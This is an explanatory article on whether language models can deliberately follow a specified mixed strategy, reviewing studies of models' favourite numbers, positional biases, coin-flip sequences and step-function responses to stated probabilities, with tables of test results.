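# Whether language models can deliberately produce a specified mixed strategy

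## What a mixed strategy requires of a language model

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation the game can reach. A pure strategy always takes the same action in the same situation. A mixed strategy gives each available action a probability, and the player chooses at random according to those probabilities. Large language models now stand in for survey respondents, write quizzes and make decisions for users, and some of these jobs require choices that vary at known rates. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a model can produce such variation deliberately.

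### Why a predictable player loses

The usual textbook example is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each turn a coin to heads or tails and reveal it at the same time. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ.

Suppose Even shows heads with probability *p*. Even earns an average of 2*p* − 1 pennies a round if Odd always shows heads, and 1 − 2*p* if Odd always shows tails. An Odd who has learned *p* picks whichever is worse for Even. Even then loses a penny a round by always showing heads, loses an average of 0.4 pennies by showing heads 70% of the time, and avoids a loss only at *p* = 1/2. The same calculation applies to Odd, so the pair of half-and-half strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Even's choices must also be unpredictable, because an Even who strictly alternates heads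 and tails shows heads half the time but loses every round once Odd has spotted the pattern.

Unequal prizes lead to unequal rates of choosing each option. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gave six language models a version of the game in which the column player should choose Left half the time when the prizes are symmetric, but only a quarter of the time when the row player's prize for one of the two matching outcomes doubles.

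Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, measured how much predictability helps an opponent in a more practical setting. Their prompt cast the model as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, and it stated that each server should have an equal chance. An attacker who knows the patrol's frequencies attacks the server with the fewest inspections. A uniform patrol is the best defense, and the attack succeeds against it 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C about 70% of the time and server D about 0.1%, which would raise the attacker's success rate to 99.9%. Against the best of the three Gemini models, the attack would succeed 96.6% of the time. These rates are a worst case because Gu and colleagues calculated them for an attacker with perfect knowledge, but the models failed to produce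 the uniform strategy even though the prompt specified it.

### From token scores to a finished answer

That result may look odd, because language models already contain a random step. A model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token that could come next it computes a score, the logit, and a standard formula, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, turns the scores into probabilities:

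probability of token *t* = exp(*z*ₜ / *T*) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ / *T*)

Here *z*ₜ is the logit of token *t*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the top-scoring token. A sampler outside the model draws one token according to these probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Some systems skip the draw and always take the top token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats this "greedy" rule as a distribution that gives a single token probability 1, which in game theory is a pure strategy.

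The sampler draws faithfully from whatever probabilities it receives, so the model has to produce the right ones. Suppose a prompt asks for A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and the answer is a single token. At temperature 1, the logit of A must exceed the logit of B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model has to compute that gap from the words of the prompt, to within a few hundredths.

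Measured gaps are often much larger. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found gaps from 3.75 to over 16 between the scores of GPT-4o's top two tokens on targets of this kind. With a gap of 14, the less likely token appears about once in 1.2 million draws. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would require a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. A model can also give an unlikely outcome too much probability. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678.

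Raising the temperature is a poor general remedy, even where the interface allows it, because it pushes all tokens towards equal probability whatever the target is. Foster saw this in the matching pennies game, where higher temperatures moved choices towards an even split. An even split is correct for the row player at every prize level but wrong for the column player at most of them.

Most answers are also longer than one token, which is a second reason that random tokens may not produce random actions. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probabilities at the first step contain no information about the choice between them. The relevant distribution is the one over outcomes. Arabi and colleagues define the probability of outcome A as the total probability of every response that ends up naming A, whether it is a single letter or three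 paragraphs of argument. A model could therefore vary its wording widely between runs and still name A every time.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the final token is close to certain once the reasoning has settled on A, so its probability describes only what happens after that choice. For this reason, Gu and colleagues based their main experiments on finished answers. Researchers usually estimate the outcome distribution by running one prompt many times and counting the answers.

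### Choosing, stating and carrying out

Playing a mixed strategy requires three separate abilities. The model has to choose a distribution that suits the situation, for example by working out that it should play Left one time in four. It may have to state that distribution in words or numbers. It also has to follow the distribution, so that its final answers name each option at the chosen rates.

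*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) describes a case where a model worked out the correct mixed strategy but did not follow it. The prompt described a short stretch of sequenced DNA that fits more than one place in a genome, and the model had to decide where to assign it. The correct policy was to answer A with probability 0.4. The model worked out this policy in all 100 runs, yet for all five models tested, the share of answers naming A was close to zero.

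The DNA result is stronger evidence than a test where the prompt supplies the numbers. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a 70/30 target and asked it to describe the distribution, it returned 0.70 and 0.30, but it could have copied those numbers from the prompt. In the DNA problem, the model had to work out the 0.4 itself, so a failure to understand the task cannot explain the missing As.

In a game, a model must both choose a mixed strategy and carry it out, so a bad result does not show which step went wrong. Foster therefore added a task with no opponent and no prizes, in which the prompt gives the probability of each action. Any error in this task comes only from carrying out the strategy.

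*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) distinguishes following a mixed strategy from calibration, a more familiar topic in machine learning. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on questions with one right answer. A mixed strategy has several acceptable answers, and all that matters is how often each one appears. A single response therefore cannot be right or wrong, since both A and B are acceptable answers to a prompt that specifies a 70/30 split between them.

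### What "deliberately" adds

To show that a model can deliberately produce a specified mixed strategy, a tester has to change the target distribution and check whether the distribution of the model's answers follows. A model that split its answers evenly between heads and tails under every prompt would look like a perfect player of matching pennies, but the split would not be deliberate, because it would stay the same whatever the model was asked to do.

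Jang and colleagues ran this check by changing the target from 70/30 to 30/70. GPT-4o's answer moved from A to B, so the instruction affected its answer, but it did not produce a mixture for either target. This pattern is a step-function response, in which the observed frequency of A stays near 0 until the requested probability reaches about one half, then jumps to near 1. A tester who tried only one target could easily miss it.

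The tester also has to keep the prompt fixed while counting the model's choices. Foster ran each problem in 12 versions that varied the letters for the two actions and the order in which the prompt listed them. In the game with symmetric prizes, Google's Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning on, chose Top in exactly half of its 1,440 replies as row player, which is the equilibrium rate. But it always chose the action listed first. Half the prompts listed Top first, so the even split came from Foster's design, and an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every move.

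The remaining condition is independence, which means that the answer to one call should not help anyone predict the next. Separate conversations mostly ensure this, since no call's input includes text from another. The sampler must also use fresh randomness each time. Misaki and Akiba give every call its own seed (the starting value from which a computer generates random-looking numbers), because the same prompt with the same seed would return the same answer.

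### Measuring the error

The usual yardstick is total variation distance, or TV. For an observed distribution *p* and a target *q*,

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over the options *x*. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Jang and colleagues' test with the 70/30 target makes a simple case. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, so the observed distribution was 100/0. The differences are 0.30 for A and 0.30 for B, half their sum is 0.30, and the TV is 0.30.

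A model that always names the most likely option has a total variation distance (TV) equal to the combined probability of the other options. This is 0.50 for a fair coin but only 0.01 for a 99/1 target, so a low TV on a lopsided target is weak evidence of mixing. TV also does not measure order, so a model that strictly alternates between heads and tails has a TV of 0 for a fair coin, the best possible score.

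Even a perfect sampler's observed frequencies will usually differ slightly from the target probabilities in a finite run. If an option has probability *p* and the tester makes *n* independent draws, its observed frequency has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a probability of one half and 100 draws, that is 5 percentage points, so a fair coin will often land heads 45 or 55 times. The table gives the standard errors for larger runs of a fair coin.

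| Draws | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Average TV of a perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 0.01 |

By this standard, chance does not explain GPT-4o's 200 identical answers, since a true 70/30 sampler would produce such a run about once in 10³¹ attempts. Foster's own tests average over nine targets from 1% to 99%. He estimates that a model sampling exactly at the target rates would still show an error of about 2.5 percentage points with 120 answers per target and 1.3 points with 480.

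Sampling noise raises the measured TV more when there are more options. A perfect sampler over ten equally likely options shows an average TV of about 0.12 after 100 draws, three times the figure for a coin. Arabi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the perfect sampler's expected TV from the measured one, and they call the remainder excess TV. Other researchers report only whether a model passes a statistical test. A failed test shows that the sampler is inexact but, unlike TV, doesn't show by how much. At 1,000 draws, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time will fail a strict test more often than not, although its TV of 0.05 would be harmless for many purposes.

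### Independent calls and batch requests

Testers commonly collect the draws either by sending the same prompt a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, or by asking once for a list of a thousand values. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions using both methods. When asked for a list, the median model passed the statistical test for 7% of the distributions and the best passed 40%. When each draw came from a separate conversation, 10 of the 11 models passed for none.

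Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model can see its earlier draws. Independent calls all draw from the same fixed distribution, so if that distribution is wrong, the expected error levels off above zero however many calls are made. In a batch, the model sees the values it has already written, so after eight As and no B it can write a B and bring the list closer to the target. However, in the two models that Zhao and colleagues followed over longer lists, the error grew again beyond about 1,000 values.

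A list balanced in this way is arguably closer to a description of the distribution than to a series of draws from it, and Jang and colleagues classify it as such. In their experiments, GPT-4o's lists of examples had a mean TV of 0.03 against the target, compared with 0.52 for its single draws. Gu and colleagues found that some of the lists they collected repeated every ten values, which an opponent could exploit. They also found that the first values of the lists, taken across many runs, did not follow the target.

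A batch request is a fair test when the user wants a whole list, such as a month of inspection dates drawn up in advance. It reveals little about a patrol agent that has to name one server in each new conversation.

Many copies of one model running at once are also in that second situation. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes such symmetry as likely to be common where AI systems share source code or learned parameters. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) shows in a simple example that randomizing can help a team whose members must all follow the same rule. If every copy runs the same policy on the same prompt, they can act differently by design only if that policy is mixed.

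## Tests in which models are asked to pick at random

The simplest mixed strategy to specify is a uniform one, in which every option has the same probability. A prompt can ask for it without stating any probabilities. In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked GPT-4 (2023) and OpenAI's code-writing model Codex (2021) for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both models returned some values far more often than others.

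A model asked to pick at random may choose some options more often than others for several reasons. It may favor a particular value, such as 7, wherever it appears in the list, or it may favor a position in the list. If the model can see its earlier draws, those may also influence the next one. Reordering the options distinguishes a preference for a value from one for a position, and making each draw in a separate call, with no earlier draws in the prompt, rules out their influence.

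### Favorite numbers, letters and coin faces

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o (2024) for uniform random picks in five formats, with 200 independent calls for each.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Different answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 15 of 100 |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 4 of 10 |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 16 of 26 |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 2 of 2 |
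| Number between 0 and 1 | (average 0.55) | – | all from 0.27 to 0.76 |

In 200 draws, GPT-4o never named 85 of the hundred integers, whereas a perfect sampler would miss about 13. Its numbers between 0 and 1 also covered too narrow a range, running only from 0.27 to 0.76, while about half of uniform draws would fall outside those limits.

Jang and colleagues then forbade the favorite answers. GPT-4o never gave a forbidden answer, but a new favorite replaced the old one. With 42 forbidden, it answered 37 in 52% of calls, and with 7 forbidden, it answered 3 in 71%. Its letter choices were more spread out. With G forbidden, the new favorite, K, appeared in only 16% of calls. A user therefore could not fix the bias in numbers by banning 42.

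The same researchers repeated the 1-to-100 test on five other models. The last column of the table gives the TV distance from an even split in a separate fair-coin test, where 0.5 means the model picked the same face every time.

| Model | Year | Favorite from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Different numbers given | Fair-coin TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 42 | 78% | 15 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 53 | 89% | 4 | 0.269 |
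| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 42 | 91% | 8 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 0.455 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 0.195 |

GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models, came closest to picking numbers uniformly, although a perfect sampler's most common number would make up only about 3% of 200 draws. Otherwise, newer models were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number 200 times and did worse than the older GPT-4o. Results also varied by task. Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls, but its coin flips were close to even, and a fair coin would deviate at least as much about one time in eight. This is weak evidence that the model can control its probabilities, because it missed a 70/30 target by 0.295, almost exactly the error it would make by always naming the more likely option.

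Two hundred answers provide little information about the numbers a model rarely picks. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability of each integer from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers. The experiments covered 18 lines of open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024), Google's Gemma 3 (2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Ansari prompted the models for a random integer from 1 to *N*, with *N* between 5 and 100, and tested most of them with more than one prompt format. For post-trained models, 3 was the most likely answer from 1 to 5 in 30 of 33 combinations of model and format, and 7 was the most likely from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33. When *N* was above 10, the favorites varied more. From 1 to 100, the most common favorite was again 42, but in some cases it was 73, 47 or 37.

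On the longer ranges, these models mostly share the numbers they avoid. Multiples of 10 received at most 12% of their fair share of probability, and the two ends of the range received almost none, though DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception because its favorite was 1. After Ansari removed the favorite, the endpoints and all multiples of 5 from the range 1 to 100, odd numbers still received about twice the probability of even ones in the median case.

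People also favor 7, but less strongly than the models do. Ansari cites a survey in which Kubovy and Psotka asked passersby for the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind. Across that survey and three earlier studies, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, which would rule out the ends of the range and favor odd numbers. The models also avoid the ends and favor odd numbers. However, the account doesn't cover their avoidance of round numbers, and Ansari found almost no sign of the avoidance of midpoints that it predicts.

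A model can strongly favor one number even when the prompt doesn't ask for a random one. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) gave three Qwen3 models from 2025 requests such as "Give me a number between 1 and 30", to which any number in the range is a valid answer. Among the thirty valid answers, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79, and a later version of the same model gave it 0.82. The larger Qwen3-8B split almost all of its probability between 15 and 17. These results suggest that models already have strong preferences before they are asked to pick at random, and that the word "random" does not remove them. When Ansari asked the smaller Qwen3-0.6B for a random integer in the same range, the model gave 15 58% of the probability it assigned to valid answers.

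### What a near-zero p-value shows

Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 and Gemini models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 or a number between 0 and 1, with equal probability, and collected 1,024 independent draws. They then used goodness-of-fit tests to measure how far the draws differed from the target distribution. For the digits they used the chi-square test, which squares the difference between each digit's actual and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. For the continuous numbers they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual and expected share of draws below any given value.

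Both tests return a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would deviate from the target distribution at least as much as the model did by chance. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis that the model is sampling from the target when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | Year | p-value, digits 0 to 9 | p-value, numbers from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹³ |
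| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 1 × 10⁻²³⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹¹ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴³ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰³ |

Luck cannot explain any of these results. But a tiny p-value does not necessarily mean a large error, because p-values also shrink as the number of draws grows. If a model gave five of the digits a probability of 11% each and the other five 9% each, the chi-square p-value would typically be about 0.02 after 1,024 draws and below 10⁻²⁰⁰ after 100,000.

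When the number of draws is known, it is possible to work backwards from the p-value to the size of the error. For ten equally likely options and *n* draws,

χ² / *n* = 10 Σ *p*(*x*)² − 1

where χ² is the chi-square statistic and *p*(*x*) is the observed frequency of digit *x*. The sum Σ *p*(*x*)² is the probability that two answers picked at random from the sample are the same. With 1,024 draws, a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ requires a χ² above about 1,400, so this probability must be at least 24%. For Qwen3-32B it comes to about 21%, and for a uniform sampler it would be 10%. The errors were therefore large as well as certain.

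Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and changed the sampler settings that exclude unlikely tokens, but the p-values from tests of uniformity stayed close to zero. Histograms of answers from two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 models (2025) showed similar clustering.

### Position in the list

Some favorites depend on an option's position in the prompt rather than its value. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", the most common answer was "up", the third option. When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the favorites became "left" and "right", the third and fourth options, so the favorites stayed near the middle of the list. The favored position varies between tasks. In Foster's matching pennies game, Gemma 4 31B (2026) always chose the first of two actions.

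Gu and colleagues had Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (both 2025), write a multiple-choice question with four options and then give the correct answer. The correct answer was most often C, which may also reflect a preference for the middle. A student who noticed this could guess C and do better than chance.

The quiz prompt did not ask for a random position, so the result shows a habit rather than a failure to follow an instruction. The server patrol prompt did ask for equal chances, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) still chose one of the middle servers, B or C, in 99.7% of its calls. Both tests always listed A, B, C and D in alphabetical order, so they don't show whether the letter or its position affects the choice. A tester would have to shuffle the labels to find out.

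A model's statement that it chose at random does not show that it did, either. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined tests of social bias that force a model to choose between two options, including the answers that two DeepSeek models (2025), built on Llama and Qwen, described as random. On its scale, a score near 50% indicates a random choice, a higher score indicates a preference for a particular option, and a lower score indicates a preference for a position. The scores ranged from 65% to 98% across five data sets, so these models mostly favored particular options rather than choosing at random. Instructing models to answer randomly made little difference.

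### Coin-flip sequences and human sequences

The remaining source of bias, dependence on earlier draws, appears when a model writes several draws in one answer. Psychologists have studied this bias in people for decades by asking them to invent a series of coin flips. People switch between heads and tails too often, avoid long runs and tend to start with heads.

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) compared coin-flip sequences from six language models with published human results. The models were June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four open models from 2024 (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5). All six are now old, and the one labelled Llama 3.1 may actually be Llama 3, because the technical name listed for it belongs to a Llama 3 model. The main prompts asked for 20 flips in a single answer.

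About 80% of the coin-flip sequences people make up begin with heads. At temperature 1, the share was 81% for Llama 3.1, 89% for GPT-4, 94% for Qwen 2.5 and 100% for the other three models. In an earlier human study, 87% of people began with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first and 67% when they mentioned tails first. The same change in wording raised Qwen's share from 47% to 91% and lowered GPT-3.5's from 76% to 50%. Van Koevering and Kleinberg ran this comparison of models at temperature 1.5, where many answers contained too few readable flips to use, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the models did not all shift in the same direction.

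The bias on the first flip is important because no earlier flips influence it, so it reflects only the model's preference for heads or tails. In a list of 20, later tails can balance early heads, but a model that makes one choice per conversation has no later flips. Results were similar when models were asked for a single flip. At temperature 1, the share of heads ranged from 81% for Qwen to 100% for Gemma 2 and both Llama models.

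After the first flip, the models' main error was switching between heads and tails too often. Eight flips contain seven chances to switch, and a fair coin switches 3.5 times on average. People switch about 60% of the time, or 4.2 times in seven chances. Most of the models averaged around 5 switches even at higher temperatures, and at temperature 0 GPT-4 often alternated perfectly. An opponent who always bet on a switch would win about 71% of the time against a model that switches 5 times in 7.

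Because the models switched often, they produced few runs. A fair coin gives three heads in a row in about one of every eight groups of three flips, but the models almost never gave that sequence. GPT-3.5 was a partial exception and had some long runs, mostly of tails.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg measured the combined effect by fitting a statistical model that predicts each eighth flip from the seven before it. For a fair coin, the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.25. For human sequences, the error is slightly above 0.24, roughly equivalent to flips that are predictable 60% of the time. For a smaller version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, the error was 0.149, equivalent to flips that are predictable about 82% of the time. The error for Llama 3.1 at the same size was 0.248, so its flips were harder to predict than people's. An exaggerated form of the human bias was therefore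 common in models of that period, but not universal.

The cause of the switching is still unclear. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched large collections of web text and found almost no written-out coin-flip sequences that a model could have memorized. Llama 3 switched 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters, but only 38% of the time when it ran them together, which is less often than a fair coin. The bias also appeared outside coin flips. When asked to randomly assign 20 patients to treatment or control, Llama 3.1 switched between the groups 80% of the time, so anyone who knew one patient's group could usually guess the next.

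## Tests in which models are given probabilities to follow

A harder test than asking for a uniform pick is to state the probabilities and vary them. In the simplest version, the prompt gives two options and a probability for each, and the model picks one option per call. If the tester plots the observed share of an option against its requested probability, a perfect sampler's results lie close to the diagonal.

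In an early test with known distributions, *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, everyday scenarios that each followed one of five standard distributions. One scenario, for example, asked for future mathematics scores, which follow a normal distribution. In a preliminary test of GPT-3.5, the researchers collected 100 values either in a single answer or one at a time within one conversation. They tried two prompts with each method, and only one of the 20 average p-values was above 0.01, their threshold for treating the values as consistent with the distribution. They concluded that models understand distributions but struggle to sample from them. With both methods, the model could see its earlier values, so neither could show what a model does when it makes a single choice in a fresh conversation.

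### A jump at one half

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each probability. When they asked for "1" 45% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) returned it in 2% of calls. Its answers followed the step-function response across all target probabilities, almost always "0" below one half and almost always "1" above it. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest value Google's interface allowed, had essentially no effect. Seven other models showed the same jump on targets between 45% and 55%.

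The resulting error is largest, and so easiest to see, when the target is near one half. Measured by total variation distance (TV), it is 0.45 for a 45/55 target and 0.10 for a 10/90 target, and it averages 0.25 over all targets from 0 to 1.

When two options are equally likely, other preferences determine the model's choice. Yang and Zhang tested this with 11 pairs of words, giving each word a probability of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, averaged over both word orders, and it also strongly favored "1" over "0" and "human" over "alien". Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) favored "moon". Qwen 3 (2025) mostly chose whichever word came first in the prompt.

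These preferences disappeared when the target moved by one percentage point. Yang and Zhang listed one word from each pair first and lowered its probability from 50% to 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then never chose that word in any of the 11 pairs, even when it was "sun". A sampler that followed the stated probabilities would never pick a 49% option in 100 consecutive calls only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

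The pattern was less regular with three options. Yang and Zhang tested five models, fixing the probability of "1" at 40%, varying the probability of "2" from 0% to 60%, and giving the remainder to "0".

| Requested for "0" / "1" / "2" | Likeliest option | What the five models returned |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% / 0% | "0" | "0" almost every time |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | "0" | "0" in 0% to 100% of calls, depending on the model |
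| 30% / 40% / 30% | "1" | "1" almost every time |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | "2" | mostly "2", though Kimi K2 was less regular |

A rule of always naming the likeliest option explains three of these rows but not the second. In that row, "0" was ten percentage points likelier than "1", yet some models rarely or never returned it. Yang and Zhang suspected a bias against "0", against the last option in the list, or both. Whichever it was, a ten-point gap did not overcome it, though a two-point gap had been enough to override every word preference when there were only two options.

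### Nine targets and twelve versions of the prompt

Foster ran a similar test with closer control over the wording and the sampler. His prompt offers two letters, such as J and F, and tells the model to choose one with a stated probability and the other the rest of the time. The nine stated probabilities are 1%, 10%, 25%, one third, one half, two thirds, 75%, 90% and 99%. Each prompt has 12 versions, which cover every combination of three letter pairs, which letter gets the stated probability, and which letter is listed first.

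Three of his six models have open weights: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Foster ran these on his own hardware and turned off the settings that exclude unlikely tokens, so the sampler could not have removed the less likely letter. He tested each model both when it answered immediately with only a letter and when it first reasoned through the decision in writing.

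The other three are commercial models that Foster tested with reasoning on: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He calls them frontier models, but they are the smaller models in their families, so his results may not apply to the largest ones.

He collected 480 replies per target from each open-weight model and 120 from each commercial one. For a target of one half, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points with 480 replies and 9 with 120. The smaller sample can detect a step function but could miss an error of a few points.

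The table shows the results with reasoning on. The second column covers the eight targets other than one half. The next three columns cover the target of one half. They show the share of replies that chose the letter whose probability was stated, first overall and then by that letter's place in the list.

| Model | Less likely letter chosen | Share at 1/2 | Listed first | Listed second | Mean error, nine targets (points) |
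|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 960 | 63% | 67% | 58% | 16.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 of 960 | 84% | 77% | 92% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 960 | 51% | 35% | 67% | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 3,840 | 70% | 45% | 95% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 of 3,840 | 77% | 75% | 78% | 18.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 46 of 3,840 | 90% | 84% | 95% | 18.7 |

A perfect sampler would choose the less likely letter in about 166 of 960 replies, or 666 of 3,840. Haiku, Gemini Flash, Gemma and Qwen never chose it. Even when the less likely letter had a target probability of 1/3, GPT-6 Luna chose it in only 3% of replies.

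A model that always chose the more likely letter, and split its answers evenly when the target was one half, would have a mean error of 15.4 points on these nine targets. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a mean error of 15.5 points. A model that ignored the stated probabilities and flipped a fair coin every time would have a mean error of 29 points. The models therefore used the stated probabilities, but only to determine which letter was more likely.

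When the stated probability was one half, Gemini chose the letter with that probability 51% of the time, but its choices depended on the order in which the letters were listed. It chose that letter 35% of the time when it came first and 67% when it came second, so it chose the second letter about two thirds of the time in both cases. The two errors cancel in the average. With 60 replies in each group, the 32-point gap is too large to put down to chance. An opponent who could see the prompt would be right about 66% of the time by guessing the second letter.

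The other models tended to choose the letter named in the instruction. "Choose J with probability 1/2 and the other letter with probability 1/2" gives both letters the same probability but names only J. Luna chose the named letter in 84% of replies to instructions of this form, and Nemotron did so in 90%. Listing order also affected Gemma, which chose the named letter 45% of the time when it was listed first and 95% of the time when it was listed second.

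### Immediate answers from the open-weight models

The three open-weight models behaved quite differently from one another when they answered without reasoning. This table gives the share of immediate answers that chose the named letter at temperature 1, averaged over both listing orders.

| Requested | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0% | 56% |
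| 10% | 12% | 0% | 65% |
| 25% | 21% | 0% | 69% |
| 33% | 31% | 0% | 71% |
| 50% | 66% | 75% | 81% |
| 67% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 75% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 100% | 89% |

Foster tried six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and Gemma chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 immediate answers with unequal probabilities. Nemotron chose the named letter more than half the time at every target, even when the prompt gave that letter a probability of 1%. Its mean error works out to about 30 points, no better than flipping a fair coin regardless of the prompt.

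Qwen came closest to mixing. It chose the named letter 12% of the time when the target was 10%, rising to 31% when the target was 33%. Over the eight unequal targets, it chose the less likely letter 564 times, compared with an expected 666. But it chose a letter with a 1% target 18% of the time, more often than one with a 10% target, and it chose the named letter 89% of the time whether the target was 67%, 75% or 90%. These figures combine 12 prompts, so they may overstate how much Qwen's answers varied on any single prompt.

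Reasoning removed most of this variation. Qwen stopped choosing the less likely letter, and its mean error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 points. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 46 times, down from 1,450. This made Nemotron more accurate, because almost always choosing the more likely letter is closer to the targets than its earlier answers were, but neither model became better at randomizing. Higher temperatures made Qwen's immediate answers less extreme, but at every temperature each open-weight model still missed at least five of the nine targets by more than chance would explain.

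### Normal distributions, percentages and other targets

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 distributions, including some with more than two outcomes. Among them are a 70/30 choice between 1 and 0, a uniform distribution, a normal distribution, and less familiar ones that produce occasional extreme values. For independent calls, they gave the model the distribution's name and parameters and asked for exactly one number. The model therefore has to supply the distribution's shape as well as draw from it.

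The table lists how many of the 15 distributions each model passed and its error on the 70/30 target. All figures come from 1,000 draws. The error is the difference between the share of 1s in the model's answers and the share in a random reference sample. A model that always answered 1 would have an error of about 0.3.

| Model | Passed, one list | Passed, independent calls | 70/30 error, one list | 70/30 error, independent calls |
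|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

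In independent calls, seven of the 11 models had errors between 0.29 and 0.32 on the 70/30 target, about what a model would get by always choosing the more likely value. The contrast between independent calls and a single list is clearest for GPT-4o. When it wrote a list of 1,000 values, the share of 1s was almost exactly right, but when it gave one value per conversation, its error was 0.31.

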